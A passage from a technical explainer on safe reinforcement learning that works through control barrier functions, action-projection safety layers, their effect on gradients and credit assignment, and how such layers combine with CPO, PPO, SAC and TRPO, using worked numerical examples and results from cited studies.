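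If the designer knows the probability of every outcome, software can compute the safety layer before training. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for an agent on a slippery grid with lava and reports few violations from the start with risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001. Without the layer, the agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

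### Control barrier functions

*OptLayer*'s collision rule lets the arm use up its remaining distance only gradually. A control barrier function applies the same idea to any measure of safety. The designer chooses a function $h(s)$ that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The layer then permits only actions for which

$$h(s_{t+1})\;\ge\;(1-\eta)\,h(s_t),\qquad 0\le\eta\le1.$$

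With $\eta=0.1$, the robot may use up at most a tenth of its current safety margin per step. Applying the rule repeatedly gives $h(s_t)\ge(1-\eta)^t h(s_0)$, so a robot that starts in a safe state never leaves the safe set.

Consider a car travelling at $v=10$ metres per second with a gap of $D=22$ metres to a stationary obstacle. The action is the acceleration $a$, and each step lasts 0.1 seconds. If $h$ were just the gap, a one-step check would see almost no effect of braking, as with the ship in the linear layer. The designer therefore includes the speed and sets $h=D-2v$, which requires a gap of at least two seconds' travel. The car starts with $h=2$. After one step the gap is 21 metres and the speed is $10+0.1a$, so

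$$h(s_{t+1})=21-2(10+0.1a)=1-0.2a.$$

The rule requires $h$ to be at least 1.8 after the step, so $a\le-4$. If the actor proposes an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the layer brakes at 4 metres per second squared instead. The car then has a speed of 9.6 metres per second, a gap of 21 metres and $h=1.8$.

The car also has to be able to brake as hard as the rule requires. On the edge of the safe set, where $h=0$, the rule requires $a\le-v/2$. If the strongest braking is 8 metres per second squared, the car can comply only at speeds up to 16 metres per second. Above that speed, $h$ is positive in some states even though the car can't keep satisfying the rule for long. Cheng and colleagues call the need for a valid safe set a significant assumption, because finding one can take a lot of computation.

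### How model error enters the guarantee

Cheng and colleagues assume the designer has a rough model of the dynamics, whose prediction of the next state is off by an unknown error $e(s)$. They estimate this error with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives a best estimate $\mu_e(s)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_e(s)$. For a barrier function of the form $h=p^\top s+q$, the layer corrects its prediction by $p^\top\mu_e$ and subtracts a margin of $k\,|p|^\top\sigma_e$, where $k=2$ corresponds to 95% confidence.

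In the car example, $p=(1,-2)$ for the gap and the speed. Suppose the best estimate of the error is zero, with standard deviations of 0.01 metres for the gap and 0.05 metres per second for the speed. The margin is $2\,(0.01+2\times0.05)=0.22$, so the car has to brake at 5.1 instead of 4.

Uncertainty is larger early in training. If the standard deviation of the speed is 0.5, the margin is 2.02 and the rule requires braking at 14.1, which the car can't do. The quadratic program therefore includes a heavily penalized slack variable $\epsilon$, as in the multi-agent version of the linear layer. Braking at 8 guarantees only $h\ge0.58$, so the slack is $1.8-0.58=1.22$.

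If no state requires more slack than $\epsilon$, the guarantee becomes $h\ge-\epsilon/\eta$, which here is $h\ge-12.2$. At 5 metres per second, this permits a gap of −2.2 metres, so the car has already hit the obstacle. Modest shortfalls on each step can therefore remove the protection, because a small $\eta$ lets them add up over many steps.

A 95% interval covers the error in one state, but the guarantee covers a whole run only if the intervals hold in every state the car visits. If errors in 100 states were independent, all 100 intervals would hold with a probability of about 0.6%. The real probability should be higher because neighbouring states usually have similar errors. An error outside its interval also need not cause a collision. Still, the designer needs a larger $k$ to justify the same 95% confidence for a whole run.

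Cheng and colleagues tested their method in two simulations. In the first, the agent had to keep a pendulum within 1 radian of upright, using a model that overstated the pendulum's mass and length by 40%. With the barrier function, the pendulum never left the safe region during training, while TRPO and DDPG without it violated the limit severely. In the second, the agent controlled the fourth of five cars in a line and had to stay at least 2 metres from its neighbours. The model ignored drag and described the other drivers inaccurately. Agents with the barrier function had no violations, while almost all trials without it had collisions, even late in training.

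These results are encouraging, but the pendulum test doesn't match the theory exactly. The theory covers errors that depend on the state, while a wrong mass also changes the effect of each action. The error also helped the layer. The modelled pendulum needs about 2.7 times as much torque as the real one for the same acceleration, so the layer tended to push harder than necessary. A model with the opposite error would have been a tougher test.

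### The case for looser limits at first

In *Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue against enforcing the full limit from the start. If a robot avoids every obstacle before it knows the way to the target, it may settle on a long detour and never find the direct route. They propose ESB-CPO, a version of CPO with a looser constraint early in training.

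The method changes how CPO predicts the cost of a new policy. It adds a term for steps taken after the episode has exceeded its cost limit. In simplified form, the term multiplies the estimated future cost by

$$\frac{\alpha(1-\beta)}{1-\alpha},\qquad \beta=1+\min(\tanh z,\,0),$$

where $z$ is the unspent share of the cost limit and $\alpha$ falls from nearly 1 to 0 during training. If an episode has a cost of 50 against a limit of 25, then $z=-1$ and $\beta=0.24$. The multiplier is 6.9 when $\alpha=0.9$ and 0.08 when $\alpha=0.1$.

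A new policy that makes these steps less likely gets a large reduction in its predicted cost, so it can pass CPO's check while its real cost is still above the limit. As $\alpha$ falls, the reduction disappears and the original limit applies again.

Xu and colleagues compared ESB-CPO with CPO, a Lagrangian method and two other algorithms on four simulated tasks. ESB-CPO earned more reward than most of them and at least as much as the best. On a task in which a drone flies in a circle, its early costs were close to those of an agent with no limit, then fell gradually. By the end of training, its costs on all tasks were within the limit or very close to it. The limit on one task was so high that it hardly restricted the agent, so the result there is little evidence of safety. In a separate comparison on two tasks, the extra budget raised reward significantly but also made costs slightly higher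 than with plain CPO.

Other experiments support the claim that strictness slows learning. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) tested several safety thresholds and found that an agent gathered information more slowly under the stricter ones. In a simpler experiment with a two-joint arm, *OptLayer* varied the penalty for a collision. With a penalty of 20, the arm never learned to avoid collisions, and with a penalty of 1,000, it stayed near its starting position and ignored the targets.

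In *OptLayer*, a six-joint arm with hard constraints learned to reach its targets about as well as an unconstrained one. A heavy penalty can make an agent avoid a whole region, while *OptLayer* removes only the actions that break a rule. Strict limits therefore need not prevent exploration when the designer can describe the danger precisely.

Looser limits make sense when violations do little harm and the best policy is hard to reach without violations. If looser limits cause 500 extra contacts that each take a minute to repair, but lead to a route that saves 10 seconds per delivery, the robot recovers the lost time after 3,000 deliveries. This calculation doesn't apply if one contact can destroy the robot or injure someone. The designer then needs a safe starting point from which the robot can expand its range. SOOPER does this by keeping the cost limit fixed and reducing its caution only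 as its model improves.

### Counting all the violations

A method can look safe because its violations happened before anyone started counting. Daneshmand and colleagues give an unusually complete count of violations. They trained three simulated robots with PPO and a pretrained backup policy, which took over when a robot's height or tilt left a chosen region. The table gives the average number of falls over ten runs, and the last column adds the falls from pretraining the backup policy.

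| Robot | PPO | CPO | PPO with a Lagrangian | PPO with backup | PPO with backup, including pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 17 | 9 | 15 | 183 |
| Ant | 37,600 | 838 | 3,586 | 866 | 18,589 |
| Go1 | 17,458 | 37,364 | 12,859 | 830 | 6,299 |

The backup policy reduced falls during main training by a factor of 255 on HalfCheetah, 43 on Ant and 21 on Go1. When falls during pretraining are included, the factors drop to 21, 2.0 and 2.8. The researchers took the backup policy from a point partway through pretraining, and these lower factors leave out the falls after that point. Including those falls lowers the factor for Ant to 1.7.

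The full count also changes the comparison with methods that need no backup policy. On HalfCheetah and Ant, CPO and the Lagrangian method had far fewer total falls than the agent with the backup policy, although they earned less reward. On Go1, that agent still had the fewest falls of the four.

Daneshmand and colleagues argue that pretraining moves falls to a place where they are cheap, such as a simulator or a test rig, and that several training runs can share one backup policy. Both points can go into the count. If a pretraining fall does a fraction $w$ of the harm of a real one and $m$ runs share the backup policy, the harm per run on Ant is equivalent to

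$$866+\frac{17{,}723\,w}{m}$$

real falls. This is below the Lagrangian method's 3,586 if $w/m$ is less than about 0.15. With falls that are equally harmful, seven runs have to share the backup policy. With a single run, a pretraining fall has to do less than 15% of the harm. No amount of sharing brings the figure below CPO's 838, though the difference is well within the variation between runs.

If the backup policy is pretrained in a simulator, the methods it is compared with should be allowed to use the simulator too. A simulator good enough to train the backup policy might also train the main policy, which would then start on the real robot with some skill. Comparing a pretrained backup policy with an agent that has had no training exaggerates the benefit of the backup.

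Violations during warm-up should count as much as later ones, since they happen on the real robot. The same applies to violations in runs used only to choose settings. Daneshmand and colleagues used 59 training runs to tune two competing methods on Go1, with about 168,000 falls in total.

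## What correction does to the agent's learning

A safety layer also changes the data the agent learns from. Suppose the actor proposes a forward speed of 1.0, the layer reduces it to 0.4, and the robot earns a reward of 0.3. The training algorithm can credit that reward to the proposed speed of 1.0 or to the executed speed of 0.4. The choice affects how quickly the agent learns and how it behaves if the designer later removes the layer.

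### The layer as part of the environment or of the policy

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, compared both treatments for layers that project actions onto a safe set. If the layer counts as part of the environment, the algorithm stores the proposed action, 1.0, with the reward and next state that followed. The critic then estimates the return from proposing an action, and the actor $\mu_\theta(s)$, with weights $\theta$, follows the critic's slope at its own proposal:

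$$\nabla_\theta\mu_\theta(s)\;\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s)}.$$

The learning algorithm itself stays the same, so this treatment works with any of them.

If the layer counts as the last step of the policy, the algorithm stores the executed action, 0.4, and the critic estimates the return from executing an action. The critic's target also has to pass the next proposed action through the layer. The actor's gradient gains a factor, the derivative of the executed action $a^*$ with respect to the proposal:

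$$\nabla_\theta\mu_\theta(s)\;\frac{\partial a^*}{\partial\mu}\;\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=a^*}.$$

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the critic on executed actions, because otherwise it assigns outcomes to actions that the robot never took. This is necessary for a cost critic that evaluates actions inside the safety layer. A reward critic can learn from proposed actions without error as long as the same layer is always on. If the layer lowers a proposed speed of 1.0 and the robot receives a reward of 0.3, then proposing 1.0 did lead to that reward. Errors occur when the critic is trained on executed actions but the actor is updated using the critic's slope at proposed actions. For example, if a critic is trained only on executed speeds up to 0.4, its slope at 1.0 is an extrapolation.

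Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same under both treatments, because the same actor with the same layer controls the robot in the same way regardless of what the algorithm records. Any difference in the results therefore comes from the learning process.

### Several proposals with one outcome

With a limit of 0.4, the layer turns proposed speeds of 0.7 and 1.0 into the same speed. The robot gets the same reward and reaches the same next state either way, so the agent can't tell the two proposals apart by their outcomes. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing.

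Aliasing does little harm when the best safe speed is 0.4, because both proposals already produce it. Suppose instead that the target is close, the best speed is 0.2, and the return is $-(a-0.2)^2$ for an executed speed $a$. Every proposal above 0.4 is executed at 0.4 and has a return of −0.04. An accurate critic of proposals is therefore flat in that region and gives the actor no gradient toward lower speeds. Exploration noise is unlikely to help. If the actor proposes 1.0 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, a proposal below 0.4 occurs about once in a billion steps.

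An inaccurate critic can do better here because a neural network tends to fit a smooth curve where the true return has a sharp corner at 0.4, which often leaves some slope above the limit. Markgraf and colleagues point out that a flat critic is a problem only to the extent that the critic is accurate.

Projection also makes the training data less varied. If the proposals follow a normal distribution with mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.2, the robot drives at exactly 0.4 on 99.4% of steps and learns almost nothing about slower speeds. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues note this concentration at the edge of the safe set in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Replacing unsafe proposals with randomly chosen safe actions gives more varied data but less control over what the robot does.

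### The derivative of a projection

When the layer is part of the policy, the lost learning signal can be calculated exactly. For a single linear constraint, the closed-form projection derived earlier is

$$a^*=\mu-g\,\frac{g^\top\mu+\bar c-C}{g^\top g}$$

whenever the proposal exceeds the limit. If the proposal changes by a small amount $\delta$, the numerator changes by $g^\top\delta$, so the executed action changes by $\delta-g\,(g^\top\delta)/(g^\top g)$. The derivative is therefore

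$$P=I-\frac{gg^\top}{g^\top g},\qquad\text{and}\qquad Pg=g-g\,\frac{g^\top g}{g^\top g}=0.$$

The actor receives the critic's slope multiplied by $P$, which removes the part along $g$ and leaves only the part parallel to the boundary.

For the robot with $g=(0.5,\,0.1)$,

$$P\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.04&-0.19\\-0.19&0.96\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the critic's slope is $(-1,\,0)$, which means the robot should slow down, the actor receives about $(-0.04,\,0.19)$. The signal to slow down has almost vanished, and the remaining signal is mostly to move sideways. If the action has only one component, $P=1-1=0$ and the actor learns nothing from that state. The same happens in a corner where two walls block both components of a two-component action.

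*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) derives the general version, which also covers curved boundaries, and shows that leaving out this factor generally biases the policy gradient. For example, if the critic assigned higher values to higher speeds, the actor would keep raising its proposed speed even though the executed speed hardly changed.

Gros and colleagues also found that projection can make Q-learning, which directly chooses the action with the best estimate, miss the best safe action. Suppose two motors should have a combined output of 1, the first is more efficient, and the return is $-(a_1+a_2-1)^2-(a_1-1)^2$. Without a limit, the best action is $(1,\,0)$. If the first motor may not exceed 0.4, projection gives $(0.4,\,0)$, with a return of −0.72. The best safe action is $(0.4,\,0.6)$, with a return of −0.36. Gros and colleagues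 recommend searching for the best action within the safe set instead of projecting the best unrestricted one. An actor-critic method can find the better action despite the projection, because it still receives a learning signal for the second motor.

The missing signal should do the most harm early in training, when a nearly random actor often proposes actions beyond the limit. *FlowPG* (2024) likewise describes vanishing gradients as a problem especially at this stage.

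### Penalties and losses that restore the signal

The usual remedy when the layer is part of the environment is to subtract a penalty for the size of the correction from the reward:

$$r-w\,\|\mu-a^*\|^2.$$

With $w=1$, the penalty is 0.09 for a proposal of 0.7 and 0.36 for a proposal of 1.0, so the critic can now distinguish them. Because the penalty is part of the reward, the critic also learns which earlier actions lead to large corrections later.

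A reward penalty can't fix the derivative $P$ when the layer is part of the policy. Researchers instead add $w\|\mu-a^*\|^2$ to the actor's loss, which pulls the proposal $\mu$ towards the executed action $a^*$. This term moves a proposal of 1.0 down to 0.4 but no further, because it is zero there. It also doesn't account for later corrections.

To overcome both limits, Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that learns to predict the total future penalty of proposed actions. The actor still follows the task critic's slope through the layer, but it also moves its proposals in the direction that lowers the expected penalty. This second adjustment doesn't pass through $P$, so it keeps its full strength.

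*Escaping from Zero Gradient* (2021) avoids the derivative. It uses the critic to find the safe action furthest in the direction of improvement, moves the executed action a small way towards it, and trains the actor to output the result. If the robot drives at 0.4, the critic rates lower speeds more highly, and the lowest permitted speed is −1, a 5% step towards −1 gives a target of 0.33. This target gives the actor a training signal to move inside the safe set.

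### Four tasks with and without the remedies

Markgraf and colleagues tested the treatments on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering a point-like robot around obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. In the navigation task, at least one obstacle always lay between the start and the goal. The safety layers used known models of the dynamics, so the comparison shows how correction affects learning without the added effect of errors in the layer.

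The table shows average returns for TD3, whose actor outputs a single action. Returns closer to zero are better. For each remedy, the table gives the best result among four penalty weights.

| Task | Environment | Environment, penalty | Policy | Policy, extra loss | Policy, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
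| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, treating the layer as part of the policy was clearly worse on three of the four tasks, and several training runs failed to converge. Both the extra loss and the penalty critic closed most or all of the gap. In the researchers' statistical tests, at least one of these remedies matched or beat treating the layer as part of the environment with a penalty on every task.

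The penalty critic did better on the two balancing tasks and the energy task, where the best actions often lie inside the safe set. The extra loss did better in navigation, where the best route runs close to the obstacles and stopping at the boundary does not hurt performance.

The comparison somewhat favours the remedies, because each had four chances to do well and the untreated versions had one. The results also vary widely, with standard deviations of about 20 for most of the navigation results. Training with the policy treatment took 3.5 to 12.5 times as long, because the software had to differentiate through an optimisation problem at each update.

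A penalty that is too strong makes the agent too cautious. On the pendulum, the agent needed no corrections under the environment treatment with a weight of 2, but its return fell from −11.5 to −45.5. On the energy task, a weight of 1 cut the average number of corrections from 17 to zero and lowered the return from −16.1 to −23.1. A low correction rate is therefore weak evidence of a good policy.

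The researchers also tested Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C), an on-policy algorithm that draws actions from a probability distribution. Its critic estimates the value of a state without taking an action as input, so its estimates can't be flat across proposed actions. Markgraf and colleagues prove that both treatments then produce identical updates, and the measured returns were the same when neither the penalty nor the extra loss was used. Aliasing still affects the estimated advantage of an individual proposal. On the pendulum, a penalty raised A2C's return from −177 to −25, and the extra loss raised it to −7.

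In the navigation task, penalties made A2C perform worse. With a penalty weight of 2, the return fell from −19.5 to −56.1, and the number of corrections rose from 57 to 100, although the penalty was meant to reduce them. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the poor results on this task partly to the difficulty of balancing safety against progress towards the goal.

### Crediting the wrong action

On-policy algorithms such as PPO need the proposed action for a further reason. After collecting a batch of data, PPO compares how likely each stored action is under the new policy and under the old one:

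$$\rho=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)}.$$

It uses this ratio to reinforce good actions and to limit how far the policy moves in one update.

If an update lowers the policy's mean from 0.9 to 0.85 and leaves its standard deviation at 0.2, the ratio of new to old probability density is 0.86 for a proposed speed of 1.0. If the algorithm instead stores the executed speed of 0.4 and applies the same formula, the ratio is 1.81.

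The ratio of 1.81 is wrong even for the executed speed. The robot drives at exactly 0.4 whenever the proposal is 0.4 or higher, which happens with probability 0.994 before the update and 0.988 after it, so the correct ratio is 0.99. The formula gives 1.81 because it uses the density of proposals at 0.4, which leaves out all the higher proposals that the layer lowered to 0.4. PPO usually stops reinforcing a good action once its ratio exceeds 1.2, so the incorrect ratio triggers this cutoff even though the policy has changed only slightly.

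The direction of learning is wrong too. For a normal distribution, the update to the mean is proportional to $(a-m)/\sigma^2$ times the advantage, which measures how much better the outcome was than expected. The factor $(a-m)/\sigma^2$ is 2.5 for the proposed speed of 1.0 and −12.5 for the stored speed of 0.4. If the outcome was better than expected, the algorithm pulls the mean strongly towards 0.4, which may help by accident. If it was worse, the algorithm pushes the mean away from 0.4 and further beyond the limit.

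Gros and colleagues prove that the correct gradient uses the probability of the proposed action and the advantage of the executed action. With this rule, the update for a worse-than-expected outcome no longer depends on how far the safety layer moved the action.

When a safety layer hands control to a backup policy, training can instead use only the steps on which the main policy acted. Daneshmand and colleagues do this while keeping PPO's ratio, and they prove that the gradient is unbiased apart from a small error from averaging over a random number of steps. The method works because the switch to their backup depends only on the robot's state. If it depended on the proposed action, leaving out the backup's steps would also remove the evidence that the proposal had triggered the switch.

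### Storing one action or both

Krasowski and colleagues compared four ways of recording a corrected step. The algorithm can store the proposed action, the proposed action with a penalty, or the executed action. It can also store two records, one for the proposed action with a penalty and one for the executed action without one. They tested these on a simulated quadrotor with four algorithms, one in two versions, and ten random seeds each.

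Storing the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest corrections, both for layers that project actions and for layers that replace them with random safe ones. On average, these agents outperformed agents with no safety layer. Storing the executed action, alone or as a second record, helped when the layer projected actions but reduced performance when it replaced them.

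The probability ratio explains this difference, because a random replacement is usually further from the proposed action than a projected action is, so the error is larger. The harm was most prominent with PPO, and Krasowski and colleagues recommend storing executed actions only for off-policy algorithms.

A layer that is still learning complicates this choice. Suppose the layer at first reduces a proposed speed of 1.0 to 0.4, but after more training reduces it only to 0.6. A stored record that links the proposal of 1.0 to the outcome of driving at 0.4 is then out of date, although one that links the executed speed of 0.4 to that outcome is still correct. An off-policy agent with a changing layer should therefore store both the proposed and the executed action at every step. The algorithm can then use the executed action for critics that evaluate the robot's behaviour, and discard or recompute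 old corrections.

*FAITH* (2026) avoids most of this problem by training the task policy with PPO on fresh data. Its safety critic, backup policy and filter learn from stored data, which preserves old examples of danger. The filter stays fixed during each policy update, so the policy doesn't learn from a batch in which the filter changes.

### Dependence on the layer

With aliasing, an agent has no reason to propose safe actions itself. If proposing 1.0 and proposing 0.4 lead to the same reward, the agent does equally well with either until someone switches the safety layer off.

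Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured this with a simulated drone that had to fly a figure of eight. The permitted area was 5% smaller than the path, so a drone that followed the path exactly would leave it. Their filter used an accurate model of the drone to check that a safe trajectory existed 20 steps ahead. They trained PPO agents with and without the filter, then tested each agent with and without it. The highest possible return was 250.

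| Training | Return with the filter | Return without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The agents that performed best with the filter could barely fly the path without it. A penalty weight of 10 removed most of this dependence while lowering performance by only 3.4 points. Without the filter, every agent broke the constraints, even those with good returns, though less often when the penalty was higher. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues conclude that the filter should stay on.

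Some methods, such as SAILR, aim to remove the layer after training. *Guided by Guardrails* (2025) found that an agent trained with a plain control barrier function as its filter learned to reach its goal but not to avoid obstacles. The study then added a penalty for departing from the filter's behaviour near danger and gradually weakened the filter during training. Interventions fell close to zero, and the agent still earned the maximum reward with the filter off. An agent that received the penalty but no corrections behaved randomly, so the reward signal was not enough by itself.

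*CBF-RL* (Ames, 2025) also combined filtering with a safety reward. The resulting policy let a real humanoid robot avoid obstacles and climb stairs without a filter. This is encouraging evidence that a policy can learn to satisfy a constraint, but successful runs can't rule out rare failures in situations that training didn't cover.

*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) instead keeps the same filter during training and use. Its policies learn tactics that avoid unnecessary interventions. This is the safer design if the filter takes little enough computation to run all the time, and it removes the need to prove that the policy is safe without the filter.

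### Whether filtering slows learning

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the best policy with an ideal filter earns exactly as much reward as the best safe policy without one. The filter blocks only actions that could take the robot out of the largest set of states from which it can stay safe forever. A safe policy passes through unchanged, so it earns the same reward. Any other policy becomes safe once filtered, so it can't earn more than the best safe policy.

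The theorem assumes that the filter is perfect, never changes and remains on after the agent is deployed. A safety layer whose cost critic is still learning does not meet the first two assumptions. The theorem also concerns the best policy that exists, which an algorithm stalled by aliasing may never find.

Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters with SAC on two driving tasks in Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by a fallback policy and allowed the action only if the car could still reach a safe stop. SAC with this filter had no violations in five runs on either task. The other filter used a learned safety value, and SAC with it had some violations, but fewer than CPO or unfiltered SAC. These counts exclude any violations during pretraining of the fallback policy that both filters used.

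When the task was to drive fast around a circle inside a wall, the agent with the simulating filter learned much faster than the others and earned more reward in the end. When the task was to reach a goal, it did not learn much faster. Oh and colleagues suggest that high rewards on the circle lead an unprotected car towards the wall, whereas many direct routes to the goal are safe anyway. Filtering therefore saves the most data on tasks where the agent would otherwise waste it on unsafe exploration.

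Agents also learned faster in the drone experiments of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues. Those trained with the filter and safe starting positions passed a return of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps than standard PPO. Some of that gain came from the starting positions, which improved learning even without the filter. Constraint violations during training fell from 82.8% of steps to 0.22%, and the remaining violations came from deliberately softening the limits.

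With the filter, each training step took about five times as long, so the agent needed roughly twice the computing time to reach that return in simulation. On a real drone that acts 50 times a second, a step lasts 20 milliseconds whether or not the filter is running, so needing fewer steps would reduce both training time and crashes.

Training with the filter gave only a small final advantage once the agent trained without it also learned from a penalty. The best such agent, penalised for each violation, had a return of 210.3 when run with the filter on, while the best agent trained with the filter had 214.1. The spread was about 14 for both. On a real drone, with policies trained in simulation, the returns were 311.7 and 316.1. The filter mainly made training safer and faster, and improved the finished policy slightly at most.

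Even a filter with a model of the vehicle may not prevent failures early in training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) trained a simulated car to drift around a course. At first, the filter changed the agent's steering heavily, but the car still strayed so far from its path that episodes ended early. The filter did speed up learning and raise the average reward, and its corrections became smaller as the agent improved.

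## Combining a safety layer with different safe-RL algorithms

A safety layer acts after the agent proposes an action and needs only that action and the state, so in principle a designer can add one to any learning algorithm. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues likewise describe filtering during training as a change that works with any reinforcement-learning controller and any filter. This is true of running the robot, but whether the agent still learns properly depends on the algorithm.

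| Algorithm family | Action to store | Source of the layer's cost estimate | Main thing to adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic off-policy (DDPG, TD3) | Both | A cost critic trained from the replay buffer | Exploration noise, which has to come before the correction |
| Stochastic off-policy (SAC) | Both | The same | The bonus for randomness |
| On-policy (PPO, TRPO) | Proposed | An extra model that takes actions as input | How the extra model gets its first data |
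| Lagrangian, on- or off-policy | As in the base algorithm | As in the base algorithm | The cost that sets the multiplier |
| Trust-region with a cost limit (CPO) | Proposed | An extra model that takes actions as input | The cost margin, and when the layer may change |

### What each family needs

DDPG and TD3 are the easiest algorithms to combine with a safety layer. Their critics already take an action as input, so a cost critic can be added alongside them, and the actor outputs a single action for the layer to correct.

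*SafeRL-Kit* lists the linear layer as suitable only for deterministic policies, although other groups have used it with PPO and TRPO. With a stochastic policy, the layer has to correct the action after the agent samples it, for the same reason that the correction has to come after exploration noise.

SAC adds another difficulty because it gives the agent a bonus for random behaviour to keep it exploring. Suppose the layer caps the robot's speed at 0.4. If the agent proposes speeds spread evenly between 0.4 and 1.0, it earns the same bonus as it would for a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.145. But the robot always drives at 0.4, so the agent earns the bonus without exploring. A penalty on the squared size of the correction would offset this, because it averages 0.12 times its weight for these proposals. This is an inference from SAC's objective, and the effect may be small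 in practice, since Oh and colleagues trained SAC with a filter successfully.

On-policy algorithms need the proposed action to compute their probability ratios. They also lack the estimate that most safety layers use, which predicts an action's cost before the agent takes it. PPO and TRPO usually learn the value of a state, averaged over the policy's actions, and work out afterwards whether a particular action did better or worse. The designer must therefore train an extra model for the layer, which requires data.

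In the *GUARD* benchmark, Zhao and colleagues collected this data by running plain TRPO for the first third of training. This meant 2 million unprotected steps for simple robots and 10 million for the most complex ones. The driving agents in *SafeRL-Kit* had a warm-up one-tenth as long as that of the simple robots. The table shows the average cost per episode at the end of training for robots that had to reach goals among eight hazards.

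| Robot | TRPO | TRPO with a Lagrangian | CPO | TRPO with linear layer | TRPO with unrolling layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 7.46 | 2.50 | 3.24 | 3.52 | 7.00 |
| Three-jointed arm | 23.86 | 2.14 | 22.10 | 0.48 | 8.68 |
| Drone | 1.68 | 1.05 | 1.02 | 0.20 | 1.12 |
| Four-legged robot | 7.97 | 2.80 | 8.12 | 45.98 | 9.22 |

The robot arm trained with the linear layer was the safest after training, but it earned less reward (4.2, compared with 6.1 for the Lagrangian method and 19.9 for plain TRPO). Over all of training, its cost rate was 0.0115 per step, twice the Lagrangian method's 0.0057 but below plain TRPO's 0.0293. If plain TRPO's rate was constant over time, the warm-up period contributed 0.0098 of the linear layer's 0.0115. The layer worked well on this robot once it was switched on, after the warm-up. With only two random seeds, the smaller differences in the table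 mean little.

An off-policy critic can shorten the period when cost estimates are unreliable, because it can also learn from logs or from another agent's runs. A designer can train such a critic alongside PPO or TRPO. The policy update then stays on-policy while the safety layer's model learns from all stored data, as in *FAITH*.

Trust-region methods have one advantage when combined with a safety layer. A fixed layer maps each proposed action to an executed one, and no such mapping can increase the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two policies, so a small change in the proposals changes the robot's behavior by at most as much. CPO's bound on cost also applies to the policy and layer together, as long as the layer is treated as part of the environment and stays fixed. If the layer also learns between updates, the new policy acts with a different layer from the one used to collect the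 data, and the bound doesn't cover the difference. To keep the bound, a designer has to freeze the layer from the start of each batch until the end of the next one, and even then the bound holds only for that frozen layer. *GUARD* tests neither part of this argument and includes CPO only as a competitor to the layers.

### Step limits and episode budgets

Zhao and colleagues set the target cost to zero for every method, which makes a limit on each step equivalent to a limit on each episode. Most experiments with Lagrangian and trust-region methods allow a positive budget instead, and a layer that limits every step can then make unnecessary corrections.

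Suppose a robot makes deliveries during an episode of 1,000 steps, with a cost limit of 25. The safe route takes 50 steps, so the robot can make 20 deliveries. A shortcut takes 40 steps, but the robot brushes a soft barrier once, at a cost of 1. With the shortcut, it makes 25 deliveries at a total cost of 25, which exactly meets the limit. A safety layer that forbids all contact blocks the shortcut, so the robot loses a fifth of its reward to avoid a cost that the limit allows.

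Loosening the layer's threshold helps less than one might expect. A cost of 25 in 1,000 steps is 0.025 per step, so with $\gamma=0.99$ the expected future cost averages $0.025/0.01=2.5$. But the estimate isn't constant. On the step that touches the barrier it is

$$\frac{1}{1-0.99^{40}}\approx3.02,$$

and it exceeds 2.5 whenever the barrier is 18 or fewer steps away. A layer with a threshold of 2.5 would still block every shortcut. A threshold of 3.02 would let the robot through, but it would also permit three contacts in a row (a discounted cost of 2.97) if no more followed.

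A layer's per-step limit can also be looser than the episode budget. If a layer tolerates an expected cost of 0.1 on each step, the total may reach 100 per episode, four times the budget. In *SafeRL-Kit*, the linear layer's limit was 0.02 per step, while the Lagrangian method's was 0.1 for the whole discounted future. A steady cost of 0.02 per step adds up to a discounted total of 2, so the layer's nominal limit was twenty times looser. The Lagrangian agent had lower episode costs than the layer, 7.3 compared with 76.3 on the speed-limit task and 9.2 compared with 12.9 in traffic, but the difference in limits complicates the comparison.

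The layer must account for the remaining budget to remove the mismatch. ProSh includes the remaining budget in the state, and SOOPER adds the cost so far to the predicted future cost before it decides whether to intervene. With such a rule, the delivery robot could use the shortcut until its budget ran out. This assumes that the designer accepts 25 contacts per episode. If each contact could injure someone, the budget should be zero for both the algorithm and the layer.

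### How a layer weakens the multiplier

*Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) points out that the Lagrangian method works with any policy-gradient algorithm, including DDPG and PPO, but often exceeds the cost limit during training. Adding a safety layer is the natural response, but the layer changes the cost that the algorithm uses to compute the Lagrange multiplier.

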